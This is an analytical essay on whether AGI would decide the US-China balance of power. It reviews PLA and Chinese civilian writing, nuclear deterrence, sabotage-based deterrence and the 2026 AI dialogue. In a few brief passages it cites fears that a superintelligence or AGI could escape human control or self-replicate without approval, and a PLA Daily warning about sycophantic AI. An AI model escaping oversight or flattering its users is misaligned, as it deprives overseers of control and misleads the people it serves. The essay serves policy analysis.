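In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in about three years. Its physicists knew roughly what they needed, which was enough uranium or plutonium for a chain reaction, while AI researchers don't agree on how to tell when they have built AGI.

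Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed such a project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs an American AI safety centre, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed a company that prepared data for AI. They accepted that a lead in AI could be decisive, and concluded that rivals would try to stop any one country from gaining it. China could see a giant American project coming and might sabotage it.

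They proposed basing deterrence on that threat and called the system mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutually assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that saw a rival bid for dominance could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of new models. If those failed, it could bomb the data centres. No state would bid for dominance knowing that its rivals could respond this way.

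The threat of sabotage works only if the rival believes that AGI would be decisive. For example, a government might rate the harm from foreign domination at 1,000 points and the downside of sabotage, including retaliation, at 50. It should sabotage the project only if it thinks the project has more than a 5 per cent chance of leading to domination. A leader convinced by Bostrom might well think so, while one who sees AI as merely a useful tool would not. American restraint under this scheme therefore depends partly on whether Beijing accepts the American theory that AGI would be decisive.

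In a later essay, dated 22 November 2026 and quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Wang found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. He was by then Meta's chief AI officer. If he is right, the country that won the race wouldn't gain the advantage, because it couldn't control what it had built.

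### Chinese authors who accept part of the claim

The founders of some Chinese AI companies want AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI," and Zhang Peng said he and his colleagues founded Zhipu to explore what AGI ultimately is. But a founder can want AGI for science or profit without believing that it would let China dominate the world. Zhu Songchun's proposal to give AGI the priority that China once gave the atomic bomb comes closer to a claim about national power.

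Among scholars, Liu and Li came close to the Western view when they called the AI race winner-takes-all. In 2018 Feng Shuai published an article whose title describes the AI age as a move towards a changed and unequal world. Jia and Wang, the two civilian scholars who think war will remain informatized, quote Feng's prediction that intelligent weapons could push actual casualties towards zero. They reply that the prediction has no factual basis and oversimplifies war.

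They also cite Luo Xi, who warned in 2019 that AI could make nuclear war more likely. Autonomous weapons might strengthen a first strike, better reconnaissance might weaken the other side's ability to retaliate, and faster decisions would leave leaders less time. An attacker with all three advantages would have part of what Bostrom describes, even without AGI.

### AI as an "enabler"

Jia and Wang make the fullest Chinese case against a decisive advantage, although their 2020 article is about the AI of its time and hardly mentions AGI. They call AI an "enabler" (赋能器), a view that Rong and Hu later rejected. They quote Engels on technical advances but don't rank AI with gunpowder or the computer.

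They argue first that a neural network sorts data and finds correlations, so it is good at tasks with clear limits, clear rules and easily scored results. They quote the economist Thomas Sargent, who described AI as statistics with a fancy name. In their view, more data and faster chips don't change this, and such systems can't evolve directly into AGI. They criticise a 2016 newspaper article in which Yuan Yi inferred from AlphaGo that computers could imitate human intuition and inspiration and might transform military command.

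Some of this argument is now out of date. The two scholars wrote two years before ChatGPT, and language models now draft reports and write programs, tasks that rarely have clear rules or an easy way to score the result. But the scholars also pointed to research on chips that imitate the brain, such as one from Tsinghua University that steered a bicycle in 2019, and they ended by warning that AI might stagnate for years and then suddenly leap forward.

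Their second limit concerns strategy. AI can help leaders by sorting intelligence reports, but relations between great powers can't always be modeled as a game with clear rules, and many important factors can't be turned into data. An algorithm that finds correlations may detect that a rival's leader often makes threats before an election, but it won't necessarily show whether he means the next threat.

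They also use the American F-22 fighter to show how slowly research becomes military power. Its prototype first flew in 1990, the aircraft entered service in 2005, and the whole programme, including production, took about 22 years. Much of that time went on testing and training. AI could shorten the training, since a program can be copied while each new pilot needs about five years. Testing, factory work and the search for rare materials would be harder to shorten. A country with a two-year lead in research might therefore see little benefit to its air force before others caught up.

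### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

Jia and Wang argue that AI can't take away a great power's ability to retaliate, and most of their reasons are physical. Software can only process the signals that sensors pick up, so a better algorithm doesn't help if the sensors miss a hypersonic missile that flies low, reflects little radar and gives off little heat. Drones with ordinary warheads can't break open a hardened silo. They would also struggle to reach mobile launchers in mountain tunnels deep inside a large country, and a limited number of underwater drones can't search a whole ocean for submarines. Drones also can't catch a ballistic missile once it is coasting through space or falling towards its target.

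They cite an estimate that China had 290 nuclear warheads in 2019, while the United States and Russia had more than 6,000 each. They take the small arsenal as a sign that China trusted its weapons to survive.

The arithmetic supports their argument. If an attacker destroyed 95 per cent of the 290 warheads China was estimated to have in 2019, 14 or 15 would be left. If missile defences then stopped half of those, about seven would arrive. Even if the attacker destroyed 99 per cent, it could expect one or two to get through the same defences. Few governments would call that a decisive advantage, and China has built many more warheads since then.

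But these limits apply to a given set of sensors and weapons, and the Western argument is that AGI would invent better ones. It might design a new way to detect submarines, or find a flaw in the computers that pass on launch orders, so that surviving missiles couldn't be launched. Jia and Wang don't consider this, because they were judging existing technology and what they could foresee from it. Their article therefore shows that today's kind of AI is unlikely to negate nuclear deterrence, but it can't establish what superintelligence would do. Liu and Li, who thought AI weakens deterrence, didn't establish this either.

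The two scholars are more optimistic about conventional war than their own argument allows. They say China and the United States deter each other because each can destroy the other's "key nodes", such as air bases, command centres and aircraft carriers. Drone swarms make such attacks easier but don't make the bases any safer. Each side can therefore do more damage, which they think makes deterrence more stable.

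A force without its nodes can't hit back very well. Suppose each side has ten nodes and a surprise attack destroys eight of one side's. If the victim's power to retaliate falls in proportion, it can destroy fewer than two in return. The attacker keeps at least eight nodes and the victim has two, so striking first is an advantage. Nuclear deterrence avoids this problem because submarines survive to retaliate. Jia and Wang suggest that swarms might one day do the same by fighting on after the rest of the force has collapsed, but they present this as a distant possibility. Until then, better weapons on both sides could make a crisis more dangerous.

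They do mention two ways things could go wrong. A country whose ordinary forces were in decline might gamble on its nuclear superiority, or conventional and nuclear weapons might become entangled. On the second, they quote Zhao Tong and Li Bin, two Chinese arms control specialists, on American underwater drones. The United States might send these drones to threaten only China's attack submarines, but Beijing couldn't be sure that its missile submarines were safe. Even if no country had AGI or a decisive lead, Beijing might respond so forcefully that Washington took the response as an attack.

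### The charge of containment

Some Chinese officials object less to the forecast than to Americans using it to justify keeping advanced chips from China. These restrictions look like self-defence if AGI would give its owner control of the world, but like an attempt to keep China poor if AI is a general technology like electricity. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed using technological monopolies and exclusive groups to stop other countries from developing AI.

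Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, made the point more cheerfully at a meeting in Shenzhen on 7 November 2026. He said China can't be after America's rice bowl, because the Chinese eat with chopsticks and the Americans with knives and forks. HK01, a Hong Kong news site, reports that he asked why AI couldn't be mainly a field for cooperation, with limited competition and no zero-sum contest. He found it absurd to treat a field devoted to intelligence with fear, suspicion and hostility, and warned against defining national security too broadly.

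Cui's view conflicts with the idea of a decisive advantage, though he wasn't answering Bostrom. In a race for domination, one side's gain is the other's loss, but trade can make both richer. This is why Cui spoke of a growing cake, and he added that the American knife and fork had quickly taken the largest slice.

The claim that AGI would decide the balance of power can be true even if it helps people who want tighter chip export controls. The charge that the claim serves containment gives readers a reason to check who benefits from it, but doesn't show where the argument about research and compounding fails. A government that needs American chips also has an interest in calling AI harmless commerce.

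The restrictions have continued during the diplomacy. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department limited remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chinese companies have used such access to rent computing power they can't buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

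### Does Beijing want AGI?

Arguments that the United States should race to build AGI usually assume that China is racing too. Matthew Johnson's article of October 2025 is the most prominent attempt to document a Chinese race, but it relies largely on policy documents that use the ambiguous phrase 通用人工智能. The Politburo used the same phrase in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, when it called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能 and to its risks, but the wording doesn't make clear which meaning it intended.

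Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reached the opposite conclusion in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (June 2025). He found little evidence that the Chinese state was directing an effort to build AGI, and he argued that talk of a race served the interests of Western companies. He acknowledged that he couldn't see into China's defence sector, which was an important gap.

Kyle Chan, a researcher at RAND, reached similar conclusions in *Does China Care About AGI?* (February 2026). He found that Chinese policy documents rarely mention AGI. The term also didn't come up at the Politburo study session on AI that Xi led in April 2025. The government's AI+ plan of August 2025 aims for 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet these targets with models no better than today's if enough people and firms used them.

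Chan also documented the ambitions of DeepSeek and Zhipu to build AGI. His evidence suggests a division in which some companies want AGI and the state mainly wants factories, hospitals and offices to use AI. Computing power is a problem for the companies. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen team, said American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much of it as Chinese ones.

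Chan and Ó hÉigeartaigh make the stronger case about what the Chinese government has said it wants. This is only partly reassuring to American planners, because if DeepSeek built AGI for its own reasons, the Party could probably take control of it quickly, whatever the state had planned. Planners have to watch what Chinese laboratories can do as well as what Beijing intends. But the Commission called for a race, and its case is much weaker if the Chinese government isn't racing.

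### A dialogue with two names

Other Chinese replies describe advanced AI as a danger to everyone. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, met in Beijing and signed a statement of red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This shows that the signatories take the first steps of Bostrom's argument seriously, although they draw a different conclusion from it.

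Governments have moved more slowly. In September 2026 Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

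Chinese sources kept the ordinary term "AI". Caixin, a Chinese business publication, calls the talks the China-US AI dialogue (中美人工智能对话) and says they are about AI's risks and benefits. According to Xinhua, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke on 28 September of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI and stressed the central role of the United Nations.

"Superintelligence", or "SI", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An American official who says "SI" may mean a chatbot. Analysts already careful with 通用人工智能 now need to be just as careful with the English term, because a Chinese reader could take the dialogue's name as proof that Washington expects machines far beyond human ability.

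Economic officials run the US-China talks on AI. On 24 September a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the trade negotiations, Yicai reported. Vice-premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry's Mao Ning when the new dialogue would first meet, and she referred him to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn. Trade negotiators can discuss chips and the testing of commercial models, but they are less likely to know what the PLA is doing with AI.

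On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. The incident channel could help with that, particularly if states ever threatened to sabotage each other's AI. When a training run fails or a data centre catches fire, the owner must work out whether an enemy caused it. A quick message from the other side might calm suspicion after a real accident, but a saboteur would send the same message.

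Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and ensure it always stays under human control. Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That would go well beyond the agreement on nuclear weapons that Xi and Biden reached in 2024, but VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included it. The promise to keep people "involved" also leaves their role undefined, so an officer who only glances at a screen would satisfy it.

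The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which fits badly with Guo's wish for a system centred on the United Nations. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin five days after the summit, suggested narrowing the next talks to what developers must do before they release a system. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that officials had set the next round for 27 November. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

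### Which steps do Chinese authors accept?

The Chinese replies are easier to compare with the Western argument one step at a time.

| Western step | Closest Chinese agreement | Main Chinese objection |
|---|---|---|
| AI will match human researchers | DeepSeek and Zhipu aim for AGI | Jia and Wang: present methods can't lead there directly |
| It will speed up research | Rong and Hu say so in one sentence | None of substance |
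| The leader's advantage will grow | Liu and Li call the race winner-takes-all | Cui: both countries can gain |
| The lead will overcome nuclear deterrence | Luo Xi fears that AI weakens retaliation | Jia and Wang: physical limits protect the weapons |

The disagreement is sharpest over the first and last steps. Even Jia and Wang accept a mild form of the second, since they mention that AI helps basic research. The third step gets the least attention, although Bostrom's argument depends on it most. Liu and Li assert that the winner takes all, and Cui that everyone can win, but none of them calculates how fast a lead would grow or how long a rival would need to catch up by copying.

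Chinese strategists may have thought more about AGI and the balance of power than the few public texts suggest. China announced its first atomic bomb only after exploding it in 1964, and the PLA still keeps its strategic guideline secret. Beijing's published plans would probably look much the same if it had a secret AGI programme.

Silence can still be useful evidence when it follows open publication. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. DeepSeek has published its main models for anyone to download. If it and several other Chinese laboratories suddenly stopped releasing models, the reasons might be commercial, but foreign analysts would have much stronger grounds to suspect a secret programme than they get from counting mentions of AGI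 in a government plan.

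## How far these writings speak for the Chinese military

Individual officers, company executives and scholars wrote nearly all the Chinese texts about a battlefield singularity, machine-led war and AGI. A signed essay shows what its author thinks and what an editor was willing to print, but it is not enough to show that the PLA shares the author's ideas or plans to act on them.

### Tests for weight

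An author's job matters because some authors can act on what they write. Liu Guozhi, who ran the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, could influence which projects got money, while Chen Hanghui, at an army command college, probably could not. Rank is a less reliable guide, because generals who run military universities publish a lot of theory but mainly command students.

A text's authority also depends on whether its author writes for himself or for an institution. Chinese Party newspapers print editorials and "commentator" articles that give the leadership's view. People's Daily also uses collective pen names, such as Ren Zhongping (任仲平), which sounds like an abbreviation of "important People's Daily commentary". Such texts are far more authoritative than an essay signed by an individual, and none of the known texts on the singularity or AGI is of this kind.

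The PLA doesn't necessarily agree with every article in PLA Daily. Lim points out that everything in the newspaper needs institutional authorization, but it has printed both Rong and Hu's doubts about controlling a superhuman AGI and many assurances that the commander will stay in charge. Lim gives more weight to positions that the newspaper has repeated for years and declined to revise. He thinks even these show only what the institution is committed to saying, which may differ from what officers privately think.

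An idea is more likely to reflect the Chinese military's views if leaders repeat it or it appears repeatedly in official documents. It is more likely still if the PLA spends money on it or trains people for it, since repeating a slogan costs nothing. But armies also fund cheap experiments to find out whether an idea works, so a small contract may show only curiosity.

### The official record

The record starts with Xi's report to the Party congress in October 2017, two years before the 2019 white paper. Bresnick (2024) writes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that Xi urged the PLA at the congress to speed up intelligentization, while Takagi writes that the concept did not come up. Bresnick is right, because the Chinese text of the report contains the phrase 军事智能化 ("military intelligentization"). A reader of the official English version could miss it, since the translators wrote "intelligent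 military".

The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that war was moving faster towards its informatized form and that intelligentized war was starting to appear. Analysts regard this as the first official use of the term "intelligentized war", according to Toyo Keizai's *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*. The white paper also lists technological surprise and a growing generation gap among the risks to China's military security, so the two fears behind much PLA research on the Third Offset have clear official backing. Its passage on future war does not mention a singularity, machine-run war or AGI.

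In October 2020 the Party's Central Committee called for the "integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization". Under the five-year plan that followed, the military was to speed this up. The wording is closer to Wang Huaimin's view that each stage grows out of the one before than to predictions of a sudden break, and it doesn't specify which decisions machines should make.

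The National Defense University's 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* brought intelligentization into the teaching of strategy. It is a textbook, so it shows what senior officers have to study but doesn't give them orders. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute published an English translation in 2022. No passage predicting a singularity or an AGI commander has since become well known, though foreign analysts have been looking for bold claims about AI. This is some evidence that the book contains no such passage, but it is weaker than a search of the full text would be, because analysts may have overlooked one.

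Takagi counts three uses of "intelligentization" in Xi's report to the next congress, in October 2022. In one, Xi told the PLA to study the characteristics and laws of informatized and intelligentized war, and in the same sentence he called for new strategy and tactics for people's war. Xi thus endorsed both the search for "laws" and the attachment to Mao.

On 30 July 2026 Xi spoke about military modernization at a Politburo study session, according to a Xinhua report quoted in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma 2026). He wanted wider military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and more development of information networks, and he told the PLA to "gradually build an intelligent military system". He also called for rigorous testing under combat conditions and said fighting ability remained the standard for judging modernization. In the remarks Xinhua reported,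 Xi did not mention a singularity, war without people or AGI, and the word "gradually" fits poorly with expecting a singularity.

The official record is limited because official documents use short formulas that leave little room for theory, and the PLA's strategic guideline is secret. But China has publicly addressed whether humans or AI should make decisions. Xi agreed with Biden in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the defence ministry has called for human primacy.

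### A general in *China Military Science*

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported on two articles in the journal *China Military Science*. A major general, probably named Zhu Xiaoqian, wrote the bolder one. He heads the Army Engineering University, which specialises in communications technology and the command of ground forces. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, which carried Bloomberg's account, he wanted the PLA to collect huge amounts of combat data and use them to display the battlefield in real time, with algorithms drawing up the best plans and AI automating decisions as events unfolded.

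Zhu didn't specify in this account which decisions he meant. They could range from choosing an interceptor for each incoming missile, which would be ordinary air defence to automate, to choosing when to land on a hostile coast, which would come close to the "AI cluster" in command that Zeng Yi imagined. His words were also translated from Chinese into English and then into Ukrainian, so "automate" could easily have been something closer to "help with" in the original.

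The rest of Zhu's argument is more familiar. He expected the contest over what people perceive and believe to replace the physical contest as the basis of advanced fighting power. He wanted breakthroughs in hypersonic weapons, anti-ship ballistic missiles and unmanned systems, and thought China could gain large strategic advantages from fairly small investments, which is the reasoning behind trump card weapons.

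The second article came from researchers at Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology. InternetUA reports that they proposed strengthening joint decision-making by people and machines, with algorithms helping commanders process information and make plans. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng recommended something similar in PLA Daily that November.

Zhu's rank and the outlet that published his article make it more likely to reflect the Chinese military's views. The article appeared within weeks of Xi's Politburo remarks, but academic journals are usually slow to publish, so Zhu may well have written it before Xi spoke. Neither Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's report mentions a singularity or AGI.

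### Studies that read many texts

Takagi avoided the risk of quoting an unusual article by reading all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily printed in 2023. He found that 132 of them, or 36 per cent, referred to intelligentization.

| Use of AI | Articles |
|---|---|
| Military decision-making | 40 |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 |
| Influencing what people think | 14 |
| Understanding the battlefield | 10 |

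Some of these articles are as bold as anything by Chen. In the later phases of one forecast that Takagi describes, AI writes whole operational plans from a commander's guidance and then dominates decisions from planning to combat. The forecast's supporters thought AI would probably reach the last phase because it had outscored 90 per cent of candidates on the American bar exam. This argument has the same weakness as the one from Go, since an exam also has fixed rules and an answer key.

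Takagi also found an article arguing that AI could approach human intelligence but not surpass it until the technological singularity, so people would rule the battlefield for the foreseeable future. The article uses "singularity" in Vinge and Kurzweil's sense, but a careless analyst searching for the word could count the article as support for Chen.

Other authors explained why language models are poorly suited to war. The armed forces collect mostly unlabelled data, enemies fill it with deception, and a model is unreliable on subjects missing from its training. Takagi concluded that the PLA knows the risks well and is betting on AI anyway, because it hopes to design a new kind of war and make its enemies fight by Chinese rules.

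Takagi's study covers one newspaper in a single year. That year was unusual because ChatGPT had just come out and Xi had just spoken about intelligentization at the congress. His figures are counts of subjects, so they don't show how many authors expected machines to take over. He usually writes "some" or "many" instead of giving a number.

Lim's count of articles that affirm the commander's final authority draws on a much larger collection, more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. He searched the full texts by computer for keywords and nearby phrases, without classifying each article by hand. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled between 2018 and 2025, so the increase in reassurances mostly reflects more coverage of the subject. A keyword search could also wrongly count an article that mentioned "human-in-the-loop" only to call it out of date.

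Bresnick looked for doubts in 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. These writers worried about jammed communications, poor sensors and data, weak testing, and AI they couldn't trust. Some feared that unreliable systems would start wars or fire on their own side. Many were also optimistic about what AI could eventually do.

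Only 20 of the 59 articles came from people at the PLA or its schools. Defence companies and institutes produced 16, civilian universities produced 12, and the other 11 came from other sources or gave no affiliation. Bresnick makes no claim about how much influence any of them has. He notes that even PLA authors may not know about the newest secret systems or may lack permission to discuss them.

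Bresnick also had to interpret polite language. An author who openly criticises the PLA risks his career, so Bresnick treated a recommendation to improve something as a sign that it was weak. This is sensible but can mislead, since an engineer may recommend better sensors simply because he makes them.

Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at RAND (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, along with public statements by senior officers. Their sample runs from January 2024 to July 2025, spanning the months before and after Rong and Hu's essay. The paper lists RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence, but it covers the PLA's adoption of AI in general.

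A New York Times study, summarised by the Bulgarian site Actualno, drew on over 100 works on AI and nuclear forces by Chinese civilian and military researchers. Many of these researchers fear that American AI could help find and destroy China's missiles. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science also argue that AI could speed up American decisions in a crisis and leave rivals less time to react. These researchers share Luo Xi's worry more than Jia and Wang's confidence.

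China has built about 320 missile silos and now has an estimated 620 warheads. Xi began expanding the nuclear force about ten years ago, before most of the writing on AI, so the expansion is not strong evidence that fears about AI drove spending. The aim was for enough weapons to survive a first strike, however the attacker found them. AI may have become an extra reason to continue.

### Money and training

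Between January 2023 and December 2024, the PLA published more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services, or about 12 a day. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, used keywords and a language model to find these requests in a larger collection of procurement documents. They then examined many of the requests concerning command, communications, surveillance and targeting.

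One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict political events from news and social media, or to find American ships and submarines. These requests support the forecasts of drone swarms and AI advisers, but the three analysts don't mention AGI in their main findings.

Most of the requests had small budgets, and many allowed only three to six months for the work. None was for a major weapon system. The analysts think many were experiments and that the PLA expected little from any single one. They couldn't tell whether the products worked or whether any unit adopted them. The collection doesn't include secret purchases. Because the requests are no longer online and the analysts don't cite them individually, other researchers can't easily check the translations.

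A contract is better evidence than a request because somebody has won the work. CSET, the research centre that published the wish list, also studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from the same two years. Dividing this number by the 9,000 requests would not reliably give the share that led to contracts, because the researchers may have collected the two sets differently, and a contract signed in early 2023 may answer a request from 2022.

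In August 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV reported on a large air force exercise in which software helped to select targets, divide firepower among them and set the order of attack for more than 100 tactical units, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. The report is evidence that the PLA uses such software, but state television had an obvious interest in making the exercise look successful. Nouwens concluded in 2025 that nobody could accurately measure how far the PLA had put AI into its forces.

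Training has followed too, though slowly. In 2022 the National University of Defense Technology began an AI course for postgraduate engineers who specialise in other subjects. Four years later a team from the university complained that the lessons were too far removed from combat, according to the Vietnamese report *Trung Quốc dạy cách đưa AI vào kịch bản tác chiến* in Tiền Phong. The team proposed building the whole course around unmanned warfare. In one exercise, students would train simulated drones to surround a valuable target. An online platform already lets students set AI programs against each other.

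Students on this course would learn how to automate much of a battle, but the same team also wanted classes on the legal limits of autonomous weapons and AI's vulnerability to bad data and cyberattack. The team insisted that people must keep command and the final decision.

### The cases compared

The table leaves out hyperwar because the idea comes from two Americans, who don't speak for the PLA. "None known" means that the idea doesn't appear in the public portions of the official statements described above.

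| Author and post | Outlet and date | Main claim | Official echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Hanghui, army command college | China Military Online, March 2016 | Combat will become too fast for the mind | None known |
| Liu Guozhi, lieutenant general, Central Military Commission | China Military Online, March 2017 | AI lets China overtake | Partial: Xi called for faster intelligentization that October |
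| Zeng Yi, Norinco executive | Forum speech, October 2018 | No people will fight | Partial: Xi called for unmanned forces in 2022 |
| Li Minghai, senior colonel, National Defense University | PLA Daily, November 2018 | A definition of intelligentized war | The term, but not his definition |
| Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng, posts not given | PLA Daily, February 2020 | Intelligence superiority is the key to winning | None known |
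| Jia and Wang, civilian scholars | Peking University journal, 2020 | War will remain informatized | Partial: the 2020 formula keeps informatization |
| Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao, civilian university | Academic paper, 2024 | AI weakens nuclear deterrence | None known |
| PLA Daily contributor | PLA Daily, December 2024 | Commanders must keep the decision | Strong: Xi and the defence ministry |
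| Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, National Defense University | PLA Daily, January 2025 | AGI may reward first strikes and escape control | For human control, but not for AGI |
| Zhu Xiaoqian, major general, Army Engineering University | *China Military Science*, August 2026 | Algorithms should plan and AI should automate decisions | Partial: Xi's remarks of July 2026 |
| Zhang Xicheng, post not given | PLA Daily, November 2026 | War advances by sudden leaps | Partial: Xi told the PLA in 2022 to study the laws of such war |

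Claims that machines will take over from people have the weakest official support. Counting Zeng's claim as partly supported is generous, because an army can build unmanned forces and still keep most of its soldiers.

The dates also show that some authors may have been echoing the leadership. The December 2024 article appeared six weeks after Xi's agreement with Biden. Zhang wrote four years after Xi had told the PLA to study the laws of intelligentized war. A match between an essay and a speech is evidence that the essay is orthodox, but the essay could have influenced the speech only if it came first. Liu Guozhi's remarks did come first, and he was senior enough that they could have influenced the leadership.

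### Does speculation become doctrine?

The best reason to take unofficial essays seriously is that some earlier ones anticipated policy. Pang Hongliang wrote in PLA Daily in January 2016 that an intelligentized revolution was beginning. Xi called for military intelligentization 21 months later, and the government included intelligentized war in a white paper in July 2019. The concept of informatized war had similarly moved from PLA Daily articles in 1995 to official planning in the following decade.

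Takagi offers two foreign precedents. German officers worked out how to fight with fast armoured forces in the 1920s, when tanks were still primitive. In the same decade, the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet claimed that bombers alone could win a war by terrorising civilians. Takagi points out that no country in the Second World War surrendered because of strategic bombing alone, yet ideas like Douhet's helped persuade Britain and the United States to build enormous bomber fleets. A forecast can shape an army's plans even if it is wrong, so the PLA may still act on Chen's ideas even if he misunderstood AlphaGo.

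People remember the essays whose ideas were later adopted. PLA Daily prints about four theory articles every Tuesday and Thursday, or around 400 a year, and most of their ideas go no further. If one idea in 50 reached a white paper, eight of each year's essays would look prescient in hindsight. An analyst reading a new essay would still be right to give its idea only a 2 per cent chance of getting that far.

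Chinese officials have also had plenty of time to adopt the term "battlefield singularity". Xi used "intelligentization" in a speech less than two years after Pang's article, but more than ten years after Chen's essay, no known official text has adopted his term. Secrecy is a poor explanation, because the PLA has let its newspapers discuss machine-speed war throughout that time. Rong and Hu's essay is much newer, so two years without an official mention of it prove little.

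### The charge of selective reading

The opposing complaint is that Western readers pick out the most alarming texts and present them as Chinese policy. Kania's use of "thinkers" for a single author is a mild case. In a stronger one, The Washington Times (2026) reported that an "internal Chinese military report" had revealed a heavy emphasis on drones and stealth aircraft. The report was a public article by Chai Shan that the PLA's own newspaper had printed the previous September.

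Foreign coverage that favours striking texts can badly distort the picture of PLA writing on AI. Suppose that 12 of Takagi's 132 articles predicted that machines would take over and the other 120 did not. If foreign journalists reported half of the 12 but only one in 20 of the rest, they would report six of each. Their readers would think that half of PLA writing on AI predicted a takeover, when the true share was 9 per cent.

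Cautious articles are easy to find. "Military rules before algorithms" (军规先于算法), printed in PLA Daily on 1 October 2026, argued that a technical lead doesn't automatically become fighting power, because guns, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only together with new organisation, tactics and command. A month later, a contributor to PLA Daily wrote that AI had made the battlefield more transparent but had not removed uncertainty from command, only moved it into every link of the chain, where it was harder to see.

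The charge of selective reading has limits, though, because foreign journalists report embarrassing texts as readily as frightening ones. Liu reported PLA Daily's warning about sycophantic AI within days. In September 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers had admitted Chinese military models lagged well behind foreign ones and served mainly to answer questions and generate content. Segye Ilbo repeated the report in South Korea. Bresnick's 59 articles were also selected, in their case for discussing problems, so they can't show that most Chinese experts are doubtful.

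Pessimistic texts need the same tests as bold ones. The researchers who made that admission work for the People's Armed Police, an internal security force that answers to the Central Military Commission but isn't part of the PLA. They may know little about the best PLA laboratories. They published in what seems to be the same minor journal as the critics of the AI course. They also had a reason to stress China's weaknesses, since they wanted it to train more specialists and build an "autonomous and controllable" AI attack network.

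That phrase is also easy to mistranslate. The Chinese is probably 自主可控, which in official writing usually describes technology that China can make and control without foreign suppliers. A translator thinking of autonomous weapons could mistake a call for Chinese-made software for a call for machines that attack on their own.

Foreign readers' choice of which texts to cite can't fully explain why these ideas seem prominent, because Takagi read the whole year's theory articles and still found the forecast that AI would dominate decisions. PLA editors also chose to print the bold texts. The next edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* would be a fairer test of their influence than another essay. If it presented the battlefield singularity or AGI as something officers must plan for, the ideas would have moved from opinion articles into teaching material, and critics could no longer attribute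 their prominence to foreign readers' selection.
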